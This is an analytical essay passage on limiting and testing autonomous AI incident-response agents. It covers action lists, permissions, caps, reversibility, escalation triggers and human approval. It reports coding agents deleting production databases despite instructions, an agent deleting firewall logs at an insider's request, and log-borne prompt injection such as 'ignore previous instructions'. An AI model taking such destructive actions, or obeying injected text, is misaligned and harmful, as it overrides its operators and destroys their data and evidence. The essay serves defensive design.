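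*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, 2026) describes tests on a network of 37 virtual machines, where programs imitated employees at work and an automated attacker had two hours. The defender could actually shut a machine down or cut it off from other parts of the network, and was penalized for the disruption. A simple program that reacted to every alert stopped the attacker but caused a lot of disruption. Agents that had learned by trial and error in a simulator did better overall. Five people with experience in log analysis did best, and handled false alarms better than any of the agents.

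None of those agents was a language model, and neither action deletes anything. But the same set-up could test an agent that removes files and accounts. Wang and colleagues already save a copy of each server before they attack it. If the agent worked on a running server, the testers could compare the server's state before the attack, after the attack and after the clean-up. They could then list what the agent failed to remove, along with anything legitimate that existed before the attack and is now missing, which the agent may have removed wrongly. The testers should then restart the server and try the attacker's stolen passwords and keys.

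A service can fail even when its own files are intact, so comparing files isn't enough. The simulated employees should keep logging in, sending invoices and opening shared documents throughout the test and for some time afterwards, because some damage appears only after a restart or when a nightly job runs.

A test of cleanup agents would have to score removing too much and leaving things behind separately, because an agent can avoid the first error by doing nothing and nearly avoid the second by wiping every machine. *StateFence* (2026), a test of security agents that read planted text, has a useful rule for scoring the first error. A case fails if the agent proposes an unsafe action, even if it also proposes a correct one.

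Asking people which clean-up they prefer would be a poor substitute for testing. In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 1,130 comparisons of plans for repairing harm caused by an agent. The raters, who weren't professional responders, favoured fast and narrowly targeted plans, even when less thorough. They also agreed with each other only slightly more often than chance. Li and colleagues used these preferences to choose between an agent's plans. After an intrusion, the same method could favour plans that leave the attacker a way back in.

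Finally, the test needs clean decoys: healthy machines and harmless files that look suspicious, such as the bundled library or an ordinary `update.exe`. The Windows instructions in SecRespond listed log-in keys that belonged to the test platform and that agents had to leave alone. Because these keys were listed, they can show whether an agent follows instructions but not whether it can recognise something harmless by itself, which an unmarked decoy would show.

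Showing that an agent rarely damages healthy machines would take a lot of decoys. If an agent damages a share *p* of healthy machines, the chance that it damages none of *n* is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. So if an agent makes no mistakes on 300 healthy machines, its true error rate could still be about 1%, which would mean damaging about 500 of the company's 49,980 healthy machines. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 healthy machines without a mistake. Those machines would also have to differ from one another, because testing 3,000 copies of the same image shows little more than testing one.

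## Limiting what the agent can do, and to how many machines at once

An agent that damages one healthy machine in every 1,000 has a 74% chance of making no mistakes in a test on 300 healthy machines. If it then acted on all 49,980 healthy machines in the invented company, it would damage about 50. So the company needs limits that still hold when the agent is wrong. It can limit which actions the agent takes, what the agent acts on, and how many machines the agent can change before somebody notices a problem.

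Software outside the model has to enforce these limits. Lemkin told Replit's agent many times to change nothing, and it deleted the database anyway. It couldn't have deleted the database if its account had lacked permission to do so.

### Closed action lists

A closed action list limits the agent to a fixed set of actions instead of letting it issue arbitrary commands. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* describes a system with six allowed actions: block an address, kill a process, quarantine a file, delete a file, disable a user account, or run a script that has a template on the central manager.

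The agent names an action and a target, such as "block 203.0.113.9", but doesn't write the command. The manager picks the template for that action on the machine's operating system and inserts the target. Before it sends the command, it checks that:

- the action is on the list;
- the target has the right format for its type;
- the finished command uses only approved programs and contains no special characters that could smuggle in a second command.

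This would prevent several of the accidents with coding agents. An agent that can't write commands can't wipe a drive by misplacing quotation marks, or run `terraform destroy` because it seems simpler. If an attacker gives a malicious file a name that works as part of a command, the last check should reject it, and the file then stays on the machine until a responder removes it by hand.

A short list also leaves out actions that a clean-up needs. The paper concedes that its list favours containment, and that installing security fixes or restoring old settings would need either a longer list or a person's approval. In one SecRespond case, the attacker had added a line to the administrator's `.bashrc` file. None of the first five actions can remove a single line, so the agent could delete the whole file, including the administrator's own settings, or leave the attacker's line in place. The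 company could add a template for removing one line from a file, but every addition gives the agent another way to do damage.

### The injection filter and the live trial

The system also uses a language model to filter log entries before they reach the agent's model. The filter checks whether an entry only describes an event or contains an instruction to the agent. It should pass a record of a failed log-in, but block the same record if somebody has added "ignore previous instructions".

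The filter was tested on 200 entries with hostile text and 1,000 ordinary ones. The model alone recognised 25.0% of the hostile entries, compared with 94.5% with the filter. The filter wrongly blocked one ordinary entry (0.1%). The median time per request rose from 0.31 seconds to 14.14 seconds, because an entry that passes needs three calls to the model instead of one. A 14-second delay is usually acceptable in a clean-up, but not in a log-in check that keeps the user waiting.

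Most of the hostile entries came from general collections of requests that people use to make chatbots misbehave. The result is therefore less relevant to an attacker who plants a believable false explanation, as in Pasquini and colleagues' tests of manipulated logs. Such an entry contains no instructions, so the filter would presumably pass it as an ordinary description.

An intruder might be able to hide an incriminating log record from the agent by adding an obvious prompt injection to it, because the main model never sees entries that the filter blocks. Blocked entries should therefore go to a human responder.

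In the live trial, the researchers staged three attacks against a test machine:

| Attack | Alerts | Proposed actions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing passwords | 26 | 36 address blocks | All correct |
| Opening a remote command shell | 14 | 1 process to kill | Right action, wrong target |
| Misusing a real account | 14 | 4 address blocks | Should have disabled the account |

That makes 36 correct proposals out of 41, or 88%, but that figure overstates the result because all 36 repeated one decision, to block the same attacker's address. The other 28 alerts led to only five proposals, none of them correct.

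The paper's conclusion that the controls limited the harm from both kinds of mistake is only partly convincing. The agent took the process to kill from the wrong field of the alert, and the check would have rejected that value because it wasn't formatted as a process number. If the field had held another process's number, the check would have accepted it and the system would have killed the wrong program.

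The controls wouldn't have stopped the four address blocks, because blocking is a permitted action and the address was well formed. Blocking the attacker's address does little harm, but the stolen account still works, so the attacker can log in from another address. A list of permitted actions limits what the agent can do wrong, but it can't make the agent take a necessary step such as disabling the stolen account.

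The checks also do not test whether a well-formed target is the right one. An order to delete the bundled library would pass all three checks on all 40,000 machines.

The trial also never tested a command on a running machine, because every action needed a person's approval and the system sent none of them. The model had only 14 billion parameters, and a current frontier model would probably choose better targets, but the checks would be no better at catching its remaining mistakes. A closed action list is worth having because it rules out malformed and improvised commands, but the company needs other limits for well-formed commands with the wrong target.

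### Permissions, protected lists and exact targets

The coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database had found an access token that worked for the company's entire cloud account. A clean-up agent needs much less access. The manager could give it a credential that permits one action, such as deleting the file with a certain hash, on 15 named machines for two hours. If the agent misreads something, or an attacker steals the credential, the damage can't spread beyond those machines.

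An expiry time also makes the company recheck periodically that its evidence still holds. But some machines will be switched off during the two hours. The laptop of an employee on holiday may come back online a week later with the malicious file still on it, so the manager has to keep a list of unfinished machines and renew the permission for them.

A protected list names the files, accounts, addresses and machines that no automatic action may touch. The invented company's list should include the servers that check passwords, the DNS servers (which translate names into network addresses), the backup system, the endpoint program, essential Windows files such as `svchost.exe`, and the responders' own accounts. The manager compares every target with the list before sending a command.

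If this list protected every file called `svchost.exe`, an attacker could protect a malicious program by giving it that name. The entry should therefore specify the file's location and Microsoft's signature as well as its name. Attackers can also take over an essential machine on the list. The agent must not skip that machine, and should pass the match to a responder, who can arrange a replacement server before cutting off the compromised one.

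The agent can use wildcards to search for files, but deleting with them is dangerous. For example, it can search for `C:\Users\*\AppData\Local\*\update.exe`, check the 12,000 matches, and list the machine, full path and hash of each file it has confirmed. The delete command should then check each hash again, in case a legitimate update has replaced the file. To identify machines, the endpoint program's permanent identifier is safer than a network address, which may later belong to a different laptop.

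A dry run selects the same targets as the real command and reports what the command would do, without changing anything. If the agent expects to delete 15 files and the dry run lists 40,000, something is wrong. But a dry run shows only the targets, and even a correct list of 15 files doesn't show that one of them produces the company's invoices.

*SENTINEL-RL* also tries to predict the consequences of each containment command by first running it in a simulated copy of the network. The copy reproduces how the machines are connected, so it can show, for example, that a command would quarantine the only working DNS server. It would not show the effect on the invoices unless someone had also copied the finance department's scripts into it.

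### Caps on speed and numbers

The constrained-action system limits how many actions it sends in each cycle and makes a rule wait before acting on the same target again. The wait prevents pointless repetition, such as dozens of blocks on one address, but only the per-cycle limit slows an agent that is acting on thousands of different machines.

The company can base the cap on how fast it can repair mistakes. If a repair takes 15 minutes, ten technicians can repair 40 machines an hour. With a cap of 40 deletions an hour, a mistake that goes unnoticed for an hour takes them about an hour to repair. Without a cap, the agent could delete the library from all 40,000 machines, which would take the same technicians 1,000 hours to repair.

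But the cap slows a necessary clean-up just as much. If 2,000 machines really were compromised, the agent would need 50 hours to clean them. It makes sense to allow more isolations per hour than deletions, since isolation is easier to reverse and cuts the attacker off while the machine waits to be cleaned.

The company also needs caps for groups of machines that do the same job. If two servers check passwords, the agent might be allowed to isolate one, but never both. A company-wide cap of 40 machines wouldn't stop it from isolating both.

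An attacker who knows about the cap can try to use it up by planting old, well-known malware on a few hundred machines, which would keep the agent busy for hours while the attacker works elsewhere. The agent should start with the most dangerous matches, and reaching the cap should alert a responder.

### Making removal reversible

Quarantining a file instead of deleting it preserves evidence and lets the company restore the file later. The quarantine should record the file's original location, permissions and hash. But quarantine protects only the file's contents, and machines still failed when McAfee's software quarantined `svchost.exe`.

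A snapshot is a copy of a machine's whole disk at one moment. Restoring one can undo an action that changed many files at once, but it also brings back whatever the attacker had installed by then and loses any work done since. For most mistakes, the company should instead copy individual files out of the snapshot. At 200 gigabytes each, snapshots of 20 machines take up four terabytes, and snapshots of 40,000 take up eight petabytes. Grigorev's agent destroyed the automatic backups together with the database, so the agent's account must not be able to delete snapshots.

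*SENTINEL-RL* requires the agent to write a reversal script for every action it proposes. The script goes on the incident ticket, and an analyst can run it with one click. This is a good rule, partly because an agent that can't work out how to reverse an action probably shouldn't take it alone. But the agent can get the script wrong, and the script is useless if the machine no longer receives commands.

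The method for undoing the agent's changes therefore must not depend on the machine being repaired. Many servers have a separate management chip that can restart them from a clean disk image even if the operating system is broken. A laptop usually needs a person with a recovery drive. If the laptop's disk is encrypted, that person also needs the recovery key, and the company shouldn't keep its only copy on a server that the agent can isolate.

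In April 2026 the Justice Department announced an operation against Russian military hackers who had changed the settings of TP-Link home routers to redirect their owners' internet traffic. After extensive tests on the affected hardware and firmware, the FBI sent the routers commands that reset those settings and closed the hackers' way in. Owners can undo the FBI's changes at any time with the router's reset button, even if the router has lost its connection.

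Agents can also repair some of their own mistakes. In *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026), the agent checks after each use of a tool whether it has caused one of a set of known problems, such as copying a sensitive file into an unprotected folder. If it has, it follows written instructions to repair the damage, ends the task, and writes a rule that blocks similar plans in future. The success rates for detection, repair and prevention were all above 90%. But a person or another model has to describe each problem in advance, and the agent makes repairs with its ordinary tools, so it can't fix a machine that won't start.

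The company should test that it can undo the agent's changes before it needs to. It can restore a quarantined file to a test machine, restart the machine and check that the affected program works again.

### CrowdStrike's update of July 2024

On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows machines with a faulty update to its endpoint program. A clean-up agent's commands reach machines in much the same way.

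CrowdStrike regularly sends its customers' machines small files that describe new attack behaviour. Its *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that one type of description had 21 fields, while the program on each machine supplied only 20 values to compare with them. This did no harm at first because every description had a wildcard in the last field, so the program never needed the missing value. The file of 19 July required a specific value there. The program tried to read a 21st value that didn't exist, and the whole machine crashed.

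CrowdStrike's validator had passed the file because it was also built on the assumption that there would be 21 values. The company's tests missed the fault because they had used wildcards in the 21st field. Several earlier files of the same type had caused no trouble, but that was no evidence that a file using the 21st field would be safe. The validator in the constrained-action system has a similar weakness, since a command can satisfy every rule the validator's designers thought of and still break the machine.

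The CrowdStrike file was live for 78 minutes, from 04:09 to 05:27 UTC, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* gives Microsoft's estimate of about 8.5 million affected devices. That was less than 1% of all Windows devices, but hospitals and airlines were among the users, and many of the machines kept restarting. Ten days later, the number of CrowdStrike's Windows programs online was back to about 99% of its level before the update.

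Testing the file on a handful of Windows machines would probably have revealed the fault, because they crashed so soon after receiving it. CrowdStrike had no staged rollout for these files but has since introduced one. Each new file now goes to a small test group first and then to successively larger groups, with a waiting period after each step and a way to withdraw the file.

Customers can now also choose when and where they receive such files. A company that buys its clean-up agent from a vendor needs the same control, because its own staged rollouts are of little use if the vendor can change every machine at once.

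### How many machines to try first

Suppose an attacker has tampered with a program on 40,000 machines, so that the clean-up really does have to reach all of them. The removal breaks an unknown share *p* of the machines. As in a test on healthy decoys, the chance that all of *n* randomly chosen machines survive is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5%, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, and solving for *n* gives:

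*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

For *p* = 2% the result is 148.3, so the company has to test 149 machines. Rarer faults need much larger groups:

| Share of machines that break | Machines to test | Broken machines if the removal reaches all 40,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 20,000 |
| 10% | 29 | 4,000 |
| 2% | 149 | 800 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 200 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 40 |

The company could start with five machines, then go to 149, then 1,500, and then the rest. It shouldn't start with 149, because a removal that breaks every machine would break all of them. A fault that breaks 0.5% of machines has a 47% chance of not appearing in the group of 149, but it would almost certainly appear in the next 1,500. It would break seven or eight of those, which the helpdesk can repair.

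In the original case, only 20 machines are compromised, so the agent can't test the deletion on 149. It could isolate all 20 at once, which cuts the attacker off everywhere, and then delete the malicious file from three of them before deleting it from the other 17. A test on three machines reliably reveals only faults that break about 63% of machines or more. But if the deletion then broke all 17, one technician could repair them in an afternoon.

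The formula assumes that the test machines resemble the rest, and often they don't. Many companies test changes first on the IT department's machines, which may not have the accounting program. In CrowdStrike's case, a first group of Macs would have shown no fault, however large the group, because machines running macOS or Linux don't use the file involved, as CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* confirms. Choosing machines at random helps, but including some of every type and from every department can work better. If the 200 machines that would break all belong to the finance department, a few finance machines in the first group will reveal the fault far more reliably than 149 random ones.

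Because some faults appear only after a restart or a nightly job, the company should restart the test machines and leave at least one night between stages. With three test groups, the attacker's tampered program stays on most of the machines for at least three nights. Blocking the attacker's known servers across the company during that time reduces the danger, although the attacker may have others.

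A random sample can easily miss rare but critical machines. If two of the 40,000 machines are the servers that check passwords, a random group of 149 has less than a 1% chance of including either. A fault that affects only those two servers would stop the whole company, so responders should clean them separately, one at a time.

The company also has to notice the failures. A crashed machine doesn't send an error message, so an agent that counts error messages would miss the crash and continue. The agent should count a machine as healthy only once it has restarted, reported back and run its normal programs. A laptop switched off for the night will look like a failure, but the resulting delay is safer than missing a real crash.

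### The FBI's removals from other people's machines

The FBI has several times removed malware from machines it didn't own, including in 2021 and between August 2024 and January 2025. In both operations, people chose the commands and tested them beforehand, so the results aren't evidence of how well an agent would choose. The operations do show how narrow a removal can be when nobody can repair the machines afterwards.

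Early in 2021, hackers exploited previously unknown flaws in Microsoft Exchange, which many organisations use to run their own email servers. They installed web shells, small scripts that let an attacker control a server over the internet. Microsoft published a fix on 2 March, and owners removed thousands of shells, but hundreds remained at the end of the month. The FBI thought most of the remaining owners wouldn't remove theirs, because each shell had a different file name and some owners lacked the technical skill.

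The FBI asked a court in Texas for permission to act for 14 days. Its affidavit, which the Justice Department's *Motion to Partially Unseal Search Warrant and Related Documents* (2021) made public, lists the exact location of each shell. For each one, the FBI would enter the shell's password, save a copy as evidence and send a command to delete that single file. The FBI (2021) later published an anonymised example of a target:

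`C:\inetpub\wwwroot\aspnet_client\system_web\CEzmlYXD.aspx`

The FBI used the shells' common folder to find them, but each delete command gave the full path of a single shell. A command to delete everything in the folder would have been simpler but might have removed legitimate files. The FBI had first tested the command on its own server, where it deleted the shell and affected nothing else. It had also briefed an outside expert on the code.

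The owners learned of the removal afterwards. The court allowed the FBI to delay notice by up to 30 days because publicity could have prompted the hackers to change the shells. According to the Justice Department (2021), the FBI then emailed the owners whose contact details were public and asked internet providers to notify the rest.

The operation removed hundreds of web shells but didn't install Microsoft's fix or look for anything else the hackers had left behind. Hackers could break into a server again through the same flaw if its owner did nothing more. The FBI and the Justice Department stated these limits in their announcements and told owners what to do next.

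The 2024 and 2025 operation targeted PlugX, malware that spreads through USB drives and that the Justice Department attributes to hackers paid by the Chinese government. Infected computers regularly contact a server at a fixed IP address for instructions. According to The Record's *China-linked PlugX malware infections found in more than 170 countries*, researchers at the French security company Sekoia took over that address in 2023 for $7, and 90,000 to 100,000 different IP addresses contacted it every day.

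The PlugX malware has a built-in command to delete itself. According to the Justice Department's *Affidavit in Support of an Application for a Ninth Search and Seizure*, the command removes its files and the registry keys that start it, stops the program, and then deletes the program and its folder. The FBI tested the command and found that it affected no legitimate files or functions. The FBI then worked with the French police, who had access to the server that infected computers contacted, to send the command to computers in the United States whenever they connected to it.

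Each warrant lasted 14 days, and the FBI needed nine of them between August 2024 and 3 January 2025. To get the ninth, it had to tell the court how the work was going and why it should continue. Renewing any expiring permission should require the same. The Justice Department reported that the operation removed PlugX from about 4,258 American computers and networks, and that the FBI was notifying the owners through their internet providers. At least 45,000 American addresses had contacted the server since September 2023, but one computer can use many addresses over time, so that count can't be used to work out what share of the infected machines the FBI cleaned.

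*Unplugging PlugX* (Aimé and Meslay, 2024) explains that the self-delete command cleans the computer but not infected USB drives, which can bring the malware back. Aimé and Meslay, who worked on the takeover at Sekoia, also developed a program that cleans any infected drive plugged in when it runs. The program has to move the user's files back to their original locations and delete the files that PlugX had gathered on the drive. They called this "very intrusive".

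A wider campaign in ten countries mostly used the simpler command, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal*. National authorities selected the networks to clean. The campaign sent 59,475 removal payloads to 5,539 addresses, an average of about 11 each. Several computers may have shared an address, or USB drives may have reinfected some computers, so the payload count is a poor measure of how many machines are clean.

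Those who ran the campaign mostly accepted incomplete removal to avoid over-removal. That seems right for strangers' computers, since they couldn't ask what was on a drive or visit to repair it. A company that cleans its own machines can ask employees to hand in their USB drives, so it has less reason to accept incomplete removal. It will also rarely be dealing with a single kind of malware that has a command to delete itself.

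### Legal objections to the FBI's removals

The FBI relied on Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, which governs search warrants. Since 2016 the rule has let one judge authorise remote searches of hacked computers across the country. Schwarz, a former cybercrime prosecutor, argues in *The FBI's New Malware Eradication Service Is on Thin Legal Ice* that the rule exists to gather evidence, not to clean victims' computers. Anyone else who deleted data from a stranger's server without permission would be committing a crime. Schwarz doubts that a search warrant is enough to make it lawful for the FBI.

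Just Security's *We’re From the Government, We’re Here to Help* defends the 2021 operation. It compares the web shells to armed bombs that a criminal gang has hidden on private property, where the owners can't easily find them and the police would be right to enter. But this defence depends heavily on the details of the operation. The article recommends that before any similar operation, the government consider whether it can identify each target precisely, whether it can avoid harming other software and data, and how far outsiders have checked its assumptions.

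Edgar (2024), in *Recent Botnet Takedowns Allow U.S. Government to Reach Into Private Devices*, thinks the removals did good but worries about what the legal theory permits. If a search warrant can authorise the deletion of malware from thousands of private devices, a later government could use a warrant to delete other data that a prosecutor considers illegal. The judge hears only the government's side and rules on probable cause, which has little to do with whether a command will break somebody's computer.

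Edgar wants Congress to pass a separate law for such operations. It would allow them only on devices hijacked from innocent owners, and only if they don't interfere with the device's legitimate functions or copy other data. Courts could take independent technical advice on what might go wrong, and the government would have to audit each operation afterwards and report any mistakes to the court.

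## When the agent should stop and ask a person

The FBI needed a judge's approval before it deleted anything from other people's servers. A company needs no warrant to clean its own machines, but it must decide which of its agent's actions a responder has to approve first. Requiring approval for every action gives the attacker time and floods the responders with requests. But if the agent never asks, it can stop the company from working before anybody knows what it was about to do.

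### The cost of acting, doing nothing and asking

Suppose the agent finds a match on a machine, and the earlier checks on the indicator put the probability that the machine is compromised at *p*. If the machine is healthy, acting on it costs the company *C*. If the machine is compromised, acting averts a loss *L*. Acting therefore has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C*, and doing nothing has an expected cost of *p* × *L*. Acting is the cheaper of the two when:

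*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

If a wrong action does as much harm as a right one prevents, the agent should act when compromise is more likely than not. If a wrong action does only a thousandth as much harm, a 0.1% probability of compromise is enough.

The agent can also ask. A responder's review costs *r*, and if the machine is compromised, the attacker does further damage *d* while the agent waits. Assume for now that the responder is always right, so that the agent ends up acting on every compromised machine and on no healthy one. The expected cost of asking is then:

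*r* + *p* × *d*

Take *p* = 0.3, which is about the precision of the test that flagged 69 machines in the invented company. Let *L* be $200,000, *r* $100 and *d* $20,000. Two possible actions then compare as follows:

| | Isolating a laptop | Deleting files on the central login server |
|---|---|---|
| Cost if the action is wrong (*C*) | $200 | $500,000 |
| Expected cost of acting now | $140 | $350,000 |
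| Expected cost of doing nothing | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Expected cost of asking first | $6,100 | $6,100 |

The agent should isolate the laptop immediately. At worst, an employee loses part of a working day, while asking first would cause over 40 times as much loss on average as acting immediately. On the login server, the agent should ask before deleting anything, because deleting the wrong file could lock everybody out. Even doing nothing would cause less loss on average than deleting without asking, because the agent's confidence is below the 71% threshold for acting.

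Comparing the cost of asking with the other two gives the range in which asking is cheapest:

*r* / (*L* − *d*) < *p* < (*C* − *r*) / (*C* + *d*)

This range runs from about 0.06% to only 0.5% for the laptop, but from 0.06% to 96% for the server, so the agent should ask about the server in nearly every case. A match on the bundled library's hash has a probability of 0.05%, just below both ranges. The agent shouldn't act on machines with this match or ask about them one by one, though a single question about the indicator itself would be worthwhile.

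Nobody knows *L* or *d* accurately during an incident, but the best choice often stays the same even when the estimates are far off. If both were 100 times smaller, isolating the laptop would still be cheapest, at $140 on average, compared with $160 for asking and $600 for doing nothing.

The calculation is much less reliable for large numbers of machines. Isolating one laptop costs $200, but isolating 40,000 costs far more than 40,000 times that, because no one is left to do the work. An agent that decides about each laptop separately could find every decision cheap and still shut down the company's work. So the company has to calculate *C* for everything the agent plans to do together, not just for the next machine.

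### Escalation triggers

Responders can estimate the four costs before an attack and use the results to set escalation triggers, which are conditions that make the agent stop and hand the decision to a responder. They won't make those estimates for every suspicious file during an attack.

Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), suggests judging the risk of automating an action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). Reach, impact and criticality raise *C*, while reversibility lowers it. Predictability determines how far the company can trust its estimate.

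For the invented company, a reasonable set of triggers would be:

| Trigger | Example | What the agent can do while it waits |
|---|---|---|
| The action is irreversible | Wiping a file server | Take a snapshot and isolate the server if another can take over |
| The machine is critical | A match on a server that checks passwords | Block the server's outgoing internet traffic but leave log-ins working |
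| There are far more matches than expected | An indicator for a rare package matches 40,000 machines | Keep searching, but change nothing on those machines |
| The evidence conflicts | A file's hash is on the list, but the file has a valid signature and is older than the attack | Watch what the file does |
| Health checks fail | Two of the first three cleaned machines don't restart | Keep the other 17 isolated and leave their files alone |
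| Data contains an instruction | A log entry tells the agent to skip a machine | Save the entry and carry on with other machines |
| The next step would get round a restriction | The central manager refuses a deletion, and the agent could do the same thing with a script | Leave the file in place and report the refusal |

Several of these conditions for stopping need a number. "Far more than expected" means little unless somebody writes down an expectation before the search, because almost any count can look plausible afterwards. If the responders expect about 20 compromised machines, they might have the agent stop and ask at 60. The limit will sometimes interrupt a clean-up that does need to reach thousands of machines, but a responder would want to hear about an intrusion that large anyway.

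An attacker who knows the triggers can also set them off. If one planted instruction halted the whole clean-up, an attacker could stop it by writing "ignore previous instructions" into a log. The agent should therefore pause only its decision about the affected machine, and the responder should treat the planted text as further evidence of an intruder. The trigger for planted instructions also misses the false diagnoses in Pasquini and colleagues' tests, because they contained no instructions. The trigger for conflicting evidence has the best chance of catching those, provided the agent has a second source that the attacker couldn't write to.

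### Keeping things safe in the meantime

Almost any cheap, reversible step that contains the attacker during the wait makes asking a person more attractive. Suppose the agent blocks the login server's outgoing internet traffic while a responder looks at the match. If the block costs $2,000 when the server is healthy, and reduces the damage during the wait from $20,000 to $2,000 when it is compromised, the expected cost of asking falls from $6,100 to $2,100.

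Containment can alert the attacker, so responders who want to remove every foothold at once may prefer that the agent only watches. They need to decide this before the agent starts, because once it has isolated a laptop, the attacker may already know they have been detected.

While it waits, the agent should also preserve evidence, including a copy of the machine's memory, which a restart would erase. Deleting logs is almost never urgent, and the agent should be suspicious of requests to do so. Guidance by six government agencies, led by Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC), describes an insider who asks an update agent with broad write access to install a security patch everywhere and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both. The agencies recommend holding any request to delete logs until a person approves it.

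The company also has to decide what happens if no one answers a request at night. The request could go to a second responder after ten minutes and to a manager after twenty, with the containment still in place. The agent should never treat silence as approval. It also shouldn't accept approvals by email, since an intruder who has stolen a responder's password could approve or reject its requests. The company needs a separate approval channel with a log-in that requires more than a password.

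### Whether there is time to ask

Attackers now use agents too. *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks*, a November 2026 alert from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), reports that the agency has responded to "numerous incidents" in which attackers used such tools against federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure. The alert uses the term "super intelligence (SI) agents" and other agencies use "AI agents", but both terms here mean programs built on large language models.

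These tools make familiar attacks faster and cheaper. The NCSC has seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September but no new kinds of weakness (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Canadian officials handled incidents in which attackers took less than three hours to go from choosing a target to gaining privileged access to its cloud systems (Greig, 2026, *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*).

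Three hours is enough time for a responder on duty to approve a request, but not for one who will see it the next morning. The same development that makes delays more harmful also makes them longer, because responders are busier. Greig cites incident response firms that saw between 30% and 100% more breaches over the past month than a year earlier.

Some people conclude that defence can't wait for a person. The NCSC is planning a national system called Cyber Shield because attackers could "move at machine speed", according to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*. Computer Weekly reports that the agency envisages agents that find weaknesses and defend against them without necessarily needing human intervention.

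Chismon, who works at the same agency, is more cautious about what agents can do today. In NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*, Chismon starts from security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' problems are political. An attacker's agent gets a clear signal when an exploit works, and a failed attempt usually does the attacker little harm. A defender's agent works on live systems, where it often can't clearly tell whether it has succeeded and a wrong move can cause the outage it was meant to prevent. Chismon therefore thinks a person has to weigh each action and answer for it, and that agentic defence isn't ready to be relied on.

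In its alert, CISA tells organisations to "designate authorized users to perform preapproved and tested containment actions during an incident". Eddy (2026), in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*, describes this as a push for speed, which is fair, because approval in advance removes a delay during the attack. But the instruction covers containment, not removal, and it mentions authorised users but not agents. Where the section on incident response does call for speed, CISA says teams should be able to "rapidly preserve forensic evidence".

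The six agencies' guidance, which CISA (2026) announced on 1 May, looks stricter. The agencies are CISA, the US National Security Agency and the cyber agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain. They recommend never granting agentic AI "broad or unrestricted access", and they tell organisations to "prevent agents from autonomously executing high-impact actions or outputs without prior human approval". Their examples of steps that need a person's review include resetting systems and deleting critical records.

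Both documents recommend minimum necessary permissions, protected logs and rehearsed incident response plans. They also recommend that people decide who may do what before an incident. A company could easily follow both by approving and testing the isolation of ordinary laptops in advance, while requiring a responder's approval for each deletion on a server.

It's less clear whether an agent may start the approved isolation by itself. The agencies also say organisations should use agentic AI only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Read literally, that could rule out most clean-up by agents, since an intrusion is neither. A looser reading would apply the limit to each action separately, which fits the agencies' advice to classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. Given the cost figures above, the looser reading is better for laptops, because making the agent wait to isolate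 one protects almost nobody and helps the attacker.

Suppose, with the same figures, that the attacker causes the entire $200,000 loss before a responder replies. Asking about the login server would then cost $60,100 on average, slightly more than doing nothing, but deleting files immediately would still cost $350,000. The probability above which immediate deletion is cheapest falls from 96% to 71%. Faster attacks are therefore a strong reason to isolate laptops without asking, but only a weak reason to delete files from critical servers on little evidence. They are also a reason to have a cheap containment step ready for those servers.

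### How reliable human approval is

All of this assumes that the responder gives the right answer, but a responder may simply accept whatever the agent proposes. Researchers call this automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's recommendation over one's own judgement. Tilbury and Flowerday (2024) reviewed how security teams use automation and warned that more of it increases the risk that analysts stop looking for evidence that would confirm or contradict the machine's output.

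Grigorev's lost database shows how easily this happens, since Grigorev approved the `terraform destroy` command without knowing what it would delete.

The 12 security staff in Moosmann and colleagues' study judged real alarms from their own workplace correctly 83% of the time. Judging an alarm isn't the same as approving a deletion, but suppose a responder approving deletions were wrong 17% of the time for both compromised and healthy machines. For the login server, wrong rejections would then add about $9,200 to the expected cost of asking and wrong approvals would add $59,500, bringing the total to about $74,800, compared with $60,000 for doing nothing. With these figures, asking is worthwhile only if the responder is right at least 87% of the time.

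*AI tools boost speed & accuracy for security analysts in SOCs* (Williams, 2025) reports that the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, tested more than 140 analysts on security alerts and found that those with an AI tool were faster and more accurate than those without. This doesn't rule out automation bias. If the tool is usually right, analysts who always follow it will do well on average and still approve its worst mistakes. A test of whether human approval works as a safeguard would have to count only the cases in which the AI was wrong.

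There is little evidence of that kind for clean-up. *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defenses* notes that studies of trust in automation remain limited in security operations. Findings from other fields may apply, but few experiments reproduce the conditions a responder works under at the end of a 14-hour shift.

People also review requests less carefully when the requests are repetitive. In the live trial of the constrained-action system, one password-guessing attack produced 36 proposals to block the same address. A person who has approved 35 such requests is unlikely to read the next one carefully and may not notice if it names a different address. Some people turn off approval prompts altogether, as many users of coding agents do.

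Security staff may not want the job of approving an agent's actions. Tilbury and Flowerday (2025), in *Human-Automation Preferences in Security Operations Centers*, surveyed 720 analysts about two stages of incident response. The analysts preferred either entirely human or fully automated handling to anything in between. An agent that proposes actions for a person to approve falls in between. People who dislike a task will probably rush through it, though the preference alone doesn't show that the arrangement works badly. Tilbury and Flowerday advise introducing automation gradually.

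### Making approvals worth having

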